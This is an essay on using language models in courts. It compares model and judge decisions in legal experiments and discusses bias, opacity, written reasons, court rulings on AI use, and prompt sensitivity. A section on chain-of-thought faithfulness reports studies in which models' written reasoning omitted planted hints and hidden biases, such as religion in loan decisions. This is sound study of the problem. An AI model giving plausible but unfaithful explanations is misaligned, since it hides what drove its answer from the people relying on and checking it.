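Judges are biased too. In experiments, the roll of rigged dice has influenced the length of sentences. A biased model might therefore still be fairer than the judge it assists or replaces. To find out, researchers need to give both the same case, but few judges are willing to take part in experiments.

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn persuaded 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a case from the international tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then gave the same case to GPT-4o for their paper *Judge AI*. In the case, a trial court had convicted a senior military commander of helping an allied army that committed war crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed"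 his help towards the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the participants received a precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which pointed to upholding the conviction, and half received one that required it, which pointed to reversal. Both precedents were real decisions of the tribunal, but neither was strictly binding. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had helped to lead a reconciliation commission after the war or an unrepentant Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

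Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Some percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results they report.

| Precedent points to | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding the conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
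| Reversing it | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing it | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not, and the same was true of the students.

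The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They discussed the statute, the precedent and occasionally policy, as judges normally do, so nobody reading a single opinion could have detected what the experiment revealed. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of runs and never cited policy. In three of the judges' 31 answers, the decision contradicted the reasons, apparently by mistake, but this never happened in GPT-4o's answers.

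GPT-4o responded to precedent more than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction in about three quarters of the runs where the precedent pointed to reversal. The students responded to precedent more strongly than GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually do.

Nearly all the difference between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row. Going by the percentages, only ten judges decided the version of the case in that row, and six of them let the sympathetic commander go. If two or three of those six had voted the other way, the contrast would be much weaker. The judges also had less than an hour for a very long case.

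The trial judgment and precedents were too long for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran had it summarize them first and work from the summaries. When they repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, the overall pattern held but 24 outcomes changed. This inconsistency doesn't show in the averages, but it matters to an individual defendant, whose case is decided only once.

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should do the same, its decisions still showed no effect of sympathy, and the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who considers the social consequences of a ruling, it still upheld the conviction but added some remarks about the realities of war.

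### Other models and an ordinary case

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and temperatures. In 12 of these runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and the other two used GPT-4.1. But the defendant's character still had a significant effect in four of the eight tests in which a model received the full documents, and in one of those four Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such effect at either temperature.

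*Judge AI* suggests that summarizing the documents may have removed the sympathetic details in the original test. This seems unlikely, because those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It is more likely that models differ.

A war-crimes appeal is unlike most of what judges do. *Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up study, used the car-accident case in which a court must choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. An injured passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law, as the materials described it, limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. Over 200 runs, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made the legally expected choice every time. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52% of the time.

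Across all versions of the case, sympathy for either side had no significant effect on these judges. Something else seems to have influenced them, because they applied the limit in only 31% of the cases they received, when the law required it in 46%. The materials describe the passenger's injuries vividly, and many judges may have thought it unjust to cut her award by two thirds, however likeable the driver was. Some weaker models, including Llama 4 Scout, also tended to avoid the limit.

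GPT-4.1 made the expected choice exactly half the time, but its errors were consistent rather than random. In one group of cases, the law of the place of the accident applied. In the other, a looser standard pointed to the law of the state where both people lived. GPT-4.1 was right every time in the second group and wrong every time in the first, apparently because it always chose the state where they lived. More runs would not have corrected this error, and the overall score alone would have made it look like random variation.

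### Is ignoring sympathy a merit?

Legal philosophers call a judge who decides only by rules and precedents a formalist. Realists reply that judges also respond to morality, policy and consequences, and many realists approve of this. By these labels, the best models are strict formalists, and the judges in both experiments were realists at least some of the time.

In the war-crimes case, the formalist has the better argument. The elements of a crime cannot depend on what one defendant did after the war. His remorse might be evidence of what he had intended, but none of the judges gave that as a reason. If a repentant commander goes free and an unrepentant one does not, on the same facts and under the same law, the courts have not treated them equally. The judges' silence about sympathy makes this worse, because the prosecution could not answer an unstated argument. Sentencing is different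 because many legal systems allow courts to consider remorse when setting a punishment. In those systems, a model that ignored remorse at sentencing would be making a legal mistake.

The limit on damages is a harder case because the judges were reacting to the rule, not the person. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down such limits. Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment, ruling that the limit violated the right to a jury trial. A realist can say that the judges had noticed an injustice that the law later corrected, and that a court staffed by GPT-5 would have kept applying the limit forever. But the Kansas court changed the rule openly and gave reasons that others could criticize, while a trial judge who quietly picks another state's law helps one passenger without changing the rule for others.

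*Silicon Formalism* also questions whether all the departures were errors. Under the looser standard, a judge weighs each state's ties to the dispute and picks the state with the most important ties. One judge made a respectable argument for Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If the standard leaves room for judgment, GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it resolved the question the same way every time, which makes it more predictable than the judges but not necessarily more faithful to the law.

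GPT-4o's resemblance to the students is weaker evidence against it than *Judge AI* suggests. Students are unfit to be judges mainly because they lack experience of witnesses, trials and the consequences of rulings, which the experiment did not test. The students may still be right to ignore a defendant's charm when deciding a point of law.

The case for strict rule-following is strongest where the law sets a single question with a measurable answer. *Judge AI* describes a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. A statistical program, not a language model, predicted this so much better than the judges that using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because they also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety. A formalist would say they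 defied the legislature, while a realist would say they protected the public from a badly written statute.

Few legal questions are as simple as that one. In the deposit case, the rule that a late landlord forfeits all deductions leaves little to judge, and a model would be right to apply it regardless of which party seemed more sympathetic. But the wording of the exception doesn't settle whether the tenant "caused the delay" by withholding her address until day twenty, so the judge has to consider what the exception is for and what would be fair. Answering such questions consistently does not show that the answers are right.

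### One model in many courts

Even if a model is less biased than the average judge, it may do more harm, because every court that uses it gets the same bias. Judges' biases partly cancel out. Suppose a state has 400 judges, some of whom lean towards tenants and some towards landlords. Their leanings average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the leanings are independent, the average across any such group of 400 will typically be off by only

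10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 points

If all 400 judges instead follow a model that leans 3 percentage points against tenants, the whole system leans by the same amount. Over 100,000 cases, tenants lose 3,000 that they should have won. An appeal would not help much if the appeal court used the same model.

This arithmetic understates the problem of bias in judges. Each tenant appears before one judge, and a tenant who draws a judge with a 10-point bias is not helped by a colleague who leans the other way. For that tenant, the model's 3-point bias would be an improvement. Judges' biases are also not independent. Judges grow up in the same society and often attend the same law schools, so a prejudice that is common in the society will be common among judges.

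Using several competing models would restore some of the variety, but it would not protect against every bias. All 19 models in the dialect study leaned the same way on professional tone and education, although nine organisations on three continents built them.

A shared bias is easier to find and correct, which is the best answer to the worry about scale. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions of the accident case 25 times. Researchers can't test a judge this way, because the judge would notice the case being repeated, even with the defendant's name changed. If a test reveals a bias, the developer can change the model for every court at once. Retraining 1,700 federal judges would take years, and Sierra Liu cites research suggesting that training against unconscious bias usually wears off within days.

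Bias in models has proved harder to correct than to measure. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, retrained models to treat tweets with the same meaning alike, whether they were in African American English or standard English. This reduced the bias for some traits when a model assessed one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it assessed two tweets side by side. Courts routinely compare people side by side, since most disputes have two parties and often two accounts of the same event.

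A developer can also correct a bias only if someone has tested for it. After tuning removed its open racial prejudice, GPT-4 would have passed a test that stated each person's race, and its prejudice against dialect would have gone unnoticed. Courts could commission paired tests on their own kinds of case, varying details that matter locally, such as dialect, immigration status or the lack of a lawyer. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model. Hu and colleagues have published a toolkit for such tests. A court that found a bias would still have to rely on the developer to fix it or stop using the product for that task, unless it ran an open model that it could retrain.

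## Opaque models and the duty to give reasons

A paired test may show that a model is biased against tenants in general, but it cannot show why a particular tenant lost. Courts normally owe her a written explanation. A model can produce one in seconds, and it may read as well as a judge's. Whether it can serve as the court's reasons depends on the purpose of giving reasons.

### What written reasons are for

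In the deposit case, the landlord complains that the tenant gave him no forwarding address until day twenty. If the judgment against him never mentions the address, he may well conclude that nobody considered his argument. If it explains that he still had ten days left to post his list, he can see why he lost. With that explanation, an appeal court can also check whether the judge read the exception for delay correctly, and the next landlord in the same position can settle instead of going to court.

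Having to write reasons also disciplines the decision-maker. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a ruling on an arbitrator who had apparently used AI, quotes an earlier appeal judgment's observation that decision-makers often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. American judges speak of an opinion that "won't write". The Quebec ruling also restates the old rule that whoever decides a case must have heard it, since a party has not really been heard if somebody else decides.

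Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinize every step of a judgment. They also point out that a judge may not refuse to decide because the law is unclear. A model does well to abstain when it has no legal authority to support an answer, but a judge must still choose and defend the choice. Linna and Linna conclude that current techniques help with narrow problems but fall short on tasks that need discretion and transparent, justifiable reasoning.

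### Secrecy, lack of expertise and unreadable computation

Opacity means that parties, judges or the public cannot find out why a system produced its output. It can have three causes, which call for different remedies.

One source of opacity is trade secrecy, where the developer knows something about how the system works but will not disclose it. The Quebec court lists this among the risks of AI because a bias is harder to find when the company refuses to discuss its algorithm. A court can remove this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure, and a buyer can do so by requiring disclosure in the contract.

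A model can also be opaque because the judge and the lawyers lack the expertise to follow information about it, even if that information is available. Training helps, and so do expert witnesses and briefs from people who understand the system.

The hardest cause of opacity to remove is the computation itself, which even the developer cannot read as a chain of reasons. Socol de la Osa and Remolina, in *Artificial intelligence at the bench*, quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the dilemma. If an output depends on billions of numbers, an explanation either simplifies them and loses accuracy, or reports them exactly and explains nothing to a human reader. Disclosure does not help. The research institute Ai2 has published the training data, code and internal numbers of its OLMo models, but inspecting every number does not show why a model preferred one answer to another. Only research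 into how models compute can remove this kind of opacity.

A litigant dealing with a commercial chatbot usually faces all three, and a court that orders disclosure may remove only the smallest of them.

### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A judge could ask the model to explain itself, but the explanation need not describe what produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought, and they produce this text by the same token-by-token prediction as the answer itself. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation is particularly dangerous in law because it can look principled while hiding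 a bias.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and approved the other, finding that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and either would satisfy a supervisor who saw only that file.

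Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. Across 2,500 applications, one model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. The study also found other unmentioned influences, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. The effects were mostly small, and for about a third of them the margin of error included zero. Even so, a court cannot tell from the explanation whether a particular applicant was among the few affected.

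*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models also give unfaithful explanations on standard test questions, even when nobody has altered the questions to provoke such explanations. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length did better but still gave some unfaithful explanations.

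### Planting a hint

Researchers can measure unfaithfulness more directly by planting the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is

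answers that switched and whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known test of this kind, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

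Young repeated the test on 12 open models released up to early 2026, with 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reached 89.9% and the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint that the wrong option is correct | Answers that switched | Reasoning mentions the hint |
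|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint most like what happens in chambers. A clerk who asks for an analysis and adds that the judge is inclined to find for the tenant has given the model a similar hint. On these figures, the model's reasoning would often leave out the judge's inclination and present the conclusion as the result of the law alone.

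The percentages depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his test for mentioning a hint was looser and that the model may have changed between the two tests. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some answers may also have switched by chance, in which case the reasoning omitted no influence. Merely moving the wrong option to first place produced 186 switches, so chance could explain a fair share of the 650 in the top row, though little of the rest. Even allowing for all this, hints still seem to influence answers often without being mentioned. None of the 12 models tested was among the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose rates may be quite different.

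Young also compared the working text with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap matters in chambers because clerks paste the final answer into their memos. A court that wants to know what influenced a draft should keep the working text too, if the product shows it.

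Models seem to be swayed more by influences they don't mention when the standard is vague. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's age or education swayed models comparing pieces of writing, though the models almost never mentioned age as a reason. Across the labels tested, verdicts shifted by an average of about 23% for creative writing and 18% for answers to factual questions. The researchers suggest that models rely more on such shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. Many legal standards, such as "reasonable", are also open-ended.

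### How far researchers can trace an answer

Interpretability research tries to find what inside a model actually causes its answers. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to detect a particular piece of information in the model's internal numbers. Young cites work that used probes to look for signs of an answer's correctness that were missing from the written reasoning, and suggests such methods could expose unfaithful explanations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the internal steps behind single answers by Claude. They reported that this took hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words, and captured only part of the computation. The methods have probably improved since, but even a modest case file runs to thousands of words.

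Researchers also disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the same explanation can pass one test and fail another, because the tests require different things. A rule requiring court software to give "faithful explanations" would therefore mean little until somebody specified the test.

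An easier approach is to change a fact in a case and check whether the model's prediction changes as it legally should. *JPO* (2026) presents a model that predicts criminal judgments. To test it, lawyers altered one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after more conventional training and 43% for the original model. In early experiments, the model that wrote the training explanations had seen the correct judgment, and its explanations worked backwards from the result. Forbidding this improved the scores.

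The 83% better supports the view that the relevant facts drive the prediction than the developers' interpretation, that the written reasoning does. A model could respond to the drug quantity and still write an explanation that did not affect the prediction. Evidence that the relevant facts drive the prediction may be more useful to a court, and it is much easier to obtain than a complete account of why a defendant received a particular sentence.

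### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

American courts faced the problem of opacity before language models existed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial program that compares an offender with groups of similar people to estimate whether he will commit another crime.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing rated him a high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to eleven years, six of them in prison. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade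 secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the score and could dispute it, and he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record. The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and the report must include a warning to the judge about the program's secrecy and about studies suggesting that it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders.

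A sentence can meet the requirement of independent reasons even if the score affected it, as long as the other reasons are enough to support it. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody can check, and at the sentencing he had named the risk assessment among his grounds for calling Loomis an extremely high risk. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The difference lies in the judge's own thinking, which an appeal court cannot observe.

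Secrecy also made the defendant's burden of proof harder to meet. Wisconsin law forbids a judge to base a sentence on gender, but the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge did so. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because Northpointe would not disclose how it did. The court held that Loomis had not met his burden, and that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate.

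Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. At the hearing the judges repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining the program, although in her view it "needed all the help it could get". A better-informed court could have overcome some of its difficulty without learning any trade secrets.

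The ruling's main safeguard, that Loomis could verify the 21 answers, is weaker for a language model. A model responds to the wording of the whole file, so a party can confirm that the file is accurate and still not know whether the facts, the spelling or the dialect determined the output.

### ChatGPT in a Colombian judgment

The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) concerned a judge who had openly quoted a chatbot. A mother had sued her health insurer to exempt her autistic son from charges for his treatment and to pay for his transport to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the decision in a judgment that included his questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

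The Constitutional Court held that the judge, not a machine, had decided the case, and that nobody's right to due process had been violated. In the judgment, he had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and the relevant precedent, and applied them to the boy's situation before turning to ChatGPT. The court found that he had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It set out twelve principles for judges, including verification and human control, and ordered the judicial council to issue guidance within four months.

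The holding depends on when the judge consulted the chatbot, which the court inferred from the order of the judgment. That order is weak evidence, because a judge could get the answer from a chatbot first and then write a judgment in which the chatbot appears last. The inference did little harm here, because the law clearly favoured the boy and the Constitutional Court itself widened his right to transport. The court did not have to say what should happen when a judge consults the model first and then rules against a party on a doubtful point.

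### An arbitrator's award in Quebec

In the Quebec ruling of April 2026, a decision failed because it lacked genuine reasons. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million for the months it had kept beds available without payment. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties had chosen from an agreed list, dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute came too late.

The Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on articles and cases that do not exist. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* explains that these were the only authorities the award relied on and were central to its analysis. The court could not overturn the award for an error of law, and it found nothing in the result that offended public policy. But the parties were entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen, and the court could not be confident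 from the reasons that they had received one.

The Superior Court of Québec still allows clerks to do research and colleagues to give advice, provided that the decision-maker stays responsible for the reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* points out that using AI was not in itself the ground for annulment, and an award might survive errors on peripheral points. A note by the law firm BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), reads the court's guidelines as covering judges too. That extension seems sensible, but a judge's authority, unlike an arbitrator's, comes from the state rather than the parties' choice, and an appeal court can correct a judge's legal errors directly.

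All these rulings leave open how to prove that a decision-maker used AI. Invented cases exposed the arbitrator, but a model's draft with accurate citations may look like a person's work. Administrative Law Matters suggests that signs of AI in a decision could justify setting aside the secrecy of deliberations and asking for the prompts. Courts may be reluctant to do this to other judges. In July 2026 a South African appeal court reviewed an acting judge's judgment that cited a non-existent case. According to City Lawyer, the court considered whether AI was responsible but declined to find that the judge had used it.

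### Judges' minds are opaque too

Nobody can directly observe how a judge reaches a decision either. The federal judges in *Judge AI* never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) tries to describe magistrates' bail decisions with simple predictive rules. For each magistrate, the researchers built a set of models that predicted the rulings about as well as possible, but no model in the set predicted certain rulings correctly. The researchers attribute this mostly to missing information and poor records, not caprice, so it is only modest evidence that judges act for hidden reasons. *The Judge Variable* (2025) found that the legal grounds of a case, such as the applicant's credibility and fear of persecution, predicted the outcome less well than institutional details did. A good predictor is not necessarily a cause, but the finding is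 a reason to doubt that written reasons record how judges decide.

Legal systems ask judges to justify their decisions, not to describe how they reached them. An appeal court checks whether the evidence supports the facts, whether the law is correct and whether the conclusion follows. If the argument holds, it does not matter whether the judge devised it or took it from a clerk. On this view, the experiments on faithfulness are irrelevant. They show that a model's reasons may not be the causes of its answer, but the same is true of a judge's reasons, and readers can check both.

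This reply works well when the law and the established facts leave only one correct result. Suppose the tenant had given her address on the day she left, and the landlord admits posting his list on day thirty-four. Under the binding ruling, he forfeits his deductions. Anyone can check the statute, the ruling and the dates. Even if the model that proposed this result had a hidden bias against landlords, the landlord lost because of the law, and a fair judge would have reached the same result.

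Checking a decision by its stated reasons works badly when sound reasons could support more than one result. Suppose that a defendant's record and offence would justify any sentence from 24 to 36 months, and that a model proposes two months more for defendants who write in a minority dialect. It suggests 30 months for one man and 32 for another who has the same record but writes in the dialect. Both sentences fall within the range and have respectable reasons behind them. An appeal court that reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong, although the second man will spend two extra months in prison because of his dialect. The same problem arose in the two loan decisions, where the same debt could justify either answer.

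Credibility raises the same problem. If the tenant and the landlord tell different stories about the burn, a judge can write that the tenant's account was consistent and the landlord's evasive. A model can write the same sentence with the parties swapped. An appeal court might spot an obvious mismatch in the transcript, but it will rarely disturb the finding because appeal courts usually defer to the judge who saw the witnesses. Many discretionary decisions are similar, including whether a tenant who gave her address on day twenty "caused the delay".

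Hidden causes do matter legally in such cases. A Wisconsin defendant has a right not to receive a sentence based on race or gender, however well the judge justifies its length. American credit law goes further. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes, a lender that acts against a consumer must state its principal reasons, and these must accurately reflect the real basis of the decision. The lender may not substitute a respectable reason that it could have had but did not act on.

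The comparison with judges shows that opacity alone does not disqualify a model, but it does not make models and judges equivalent in discretionary cases. Judges swear to be impartial, must step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and can be disciplined for prejudice. A paired test of a model, however, can find an influence that no judge would admit to. Such testing protects defendants as a group if it is done before the court uses the model, but it does not help the man sentenced to 32 months show that his own sentence was affected.

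### When the judge decides first

The objection is much weaker if the judge decides the case before asking a model to write anything. A person who heard the parties then determines the outcome, and the causes of the model's output explain only the wording. Administrative Law Matters predicts that AI could help decision-makers write clearer and better justified reasons than those they write unaided. With a model's help, a judge with hundreds of small claims could give the landlord two pages of reasons where he might otherwise get two sentences.

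The judge still has to be able to defend each line. If the draft says that the tenant's photograph shows the burn on the day she moved in, the judge can easily check the photograph and its date. If it says that the landlord forfeits his deductions, the judge has to read the ruling. The model did not watch the landlord testify, so it has no basis for saying that he seemed evasive unless the judge's notes record it. If they don't, the judge must replace the claim with a real observation or delete it. The draft may also contain a policy reason that the judge finds attractive but had not thought of. Adopting it is legitimate if the judge, on reflection, accepts it as a ground for the decision and would defend it on appeal.

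This arrangement has a drawback that courts hardly consider in their rulings. A judge who struggles to justify a result, and finds that the opinion "won't write," may realize that the result is wrong. In a landlord-tenant dispute, a model can usually produce a fluent argument for either side, so a judge who relies on it to write the opinion loses that warning. Judges would preserve most of the warning by drafting the central argument themselves and leaving the background and procedural history to the model. Asking the model for the best case against the decision would restore some of it, provided that the judge is willing to change the result.

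If the judge wrote a short, dated note of the result and main grounds before anyone opened the drafting tool, it would be better evidence that the decision came before the draft than the Colombian court had. The note could stay private unless a party later had good cause to question who decided. But it could not show that the judge was free of the model's influence if the judge learned the facts from the model's summary and that summary left out the tenant's photograph.

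## Fast-changing models and slow-moving precedent

The reasons a judge gives in one case can bind other judges for decades. In 1994 the federal appeal court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that a robber can "physically restrain" a victim without touching them, which means a longer sentence under the federal guidelines. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the court took the same view in 2013. The question arose again in 2024 in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Judge Kevin Newsom thought the old reading was wrong, but only the full court or the Supreme Court could overrule it. He accepted that the precedent decided the case and wrote separately to ask his colleagues to reconsider it.

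### What slowness is for

Precedent is partly designed to change slowly. In the deposit case, the ruling on late landlords is six years old, and since then trial judges will have applied it to landlords who were ill, landlords who used the wrong address and tenants who disappeared. Each dispute tests the rule on facts the appeal judges may not have imagined, and the losing side has a strong motive to find its weak points. If the rule works badly, someone eventually appeals, and a higher court can narrow or overrule it in a published opinion. Meanwhile, landlords can plan because they know they must post the list by day thirty.

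Because precedent changes slowly, a mistaken rule keeps doing harm until the right case reaches a court with the power to change it. If Newsom is right about "physically restrained", some robbers over the past thirty years have received longer sentences than they should have.

Models change much faster than precedent. OpenAI went through eight default versions of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025, or about one change every three and a half months. A developer can replace a model without hearing from anyone who relied on the old one, and need not say which legal answers have changed. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape these models, which makes them unreliable for judging what language means. Most updates probably make a model better at law, but a landlord cannot plan for a change in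 its legal answers if nobody has announced it.

### A trampoline and two chatbots

Newsom had consulted language models a few months before *Deleon*, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). One issue was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. American judges often give such words their ordinary meaning, the one a non-lawyer would understand. To find it, they usually consult dictionaries, and occasionally surveys or large collections of text. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

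Newsom found dictionary definitions of "landscaping" little help. Limiting the word to natural improvements would exclude walkways, and limiting it to work done for looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from the house, which Newsom had once done himself and thought of as landscaping. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard what the word ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT's answer to the second question was yes, and Bard's was that it is a matter of opinion.

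In a separate opinion, Newsom then proposed that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether models might inform their analysis. He reasoned that models learn from a huge range of text, from novels to comment threads, and so may predict how people ordinarily use words. The result in *Snell* did not depend on the answer. According to Harvard Law School, he later told a panel that he did not want judges to ask ChatGPT to answer the question before the court, though his trampoline question came close to that.

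*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a question like Newsom's assumes a single correct answer. Competent speakers disagree about whether a trampoline is landscaping, and a simple "yes" hides that disagreement. Bard's reply did mention it, so the objection applies to some answers but not to every model.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point to a more basic problem in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued *Snell*, so one of the two models was already out of date. In March 2025 they put the trampoline question ten times each to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. Newsom had only one answer from Bard, and it may have been unusual, so the difference between Bard and Gemini could be due to either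 the change of model or chance. The difference between GPT-4 and Gemini is too consistent to be chance.

### The same question in other words

Precedent requires courts to treat like cases alike. A tool that judges use to interpret contracts and statutes should therefore give the same answer to the same question, however the judge phrases it.

Even exact repetition produces some variety. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whose experiment Waldon and colleagues describe, asked a chatbot the trampoline question 100 times in separate conversations. It answered yes 68 times. In 18 answers the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it could be if certain conditions held. Two judges who each asked once would get different kinds of answer with probability

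1 − (0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.49

None of the 100 answers was a flat no, however, so the two judges would differ in emphasis more often than in result.

Small changes of wording can even reverse a model's answer. Waldon and colleagues gave Newsom's question to Ministral, a small open model, which answered that a trampoline can be a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that it typically is not. The added question seems neutral, and a careful judge might well ask it. Waldon and colleagues present this single answer from one small model as proof that the reversal can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.

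Larger experiments have had similar results. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested five legal scenarios with 2,000 rewordings of each and found that several models were considerably sensitive to the wording. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways that should all lead to the same decision. The model gave the same decision under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute.

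That result sounds worse than it is, because some of the phrasings would confuse people too. The table shows how often a model's decision under each phrasing differed from the one it gave under most of the nine. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Question put to the model | Departed from its own majority decision |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
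| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

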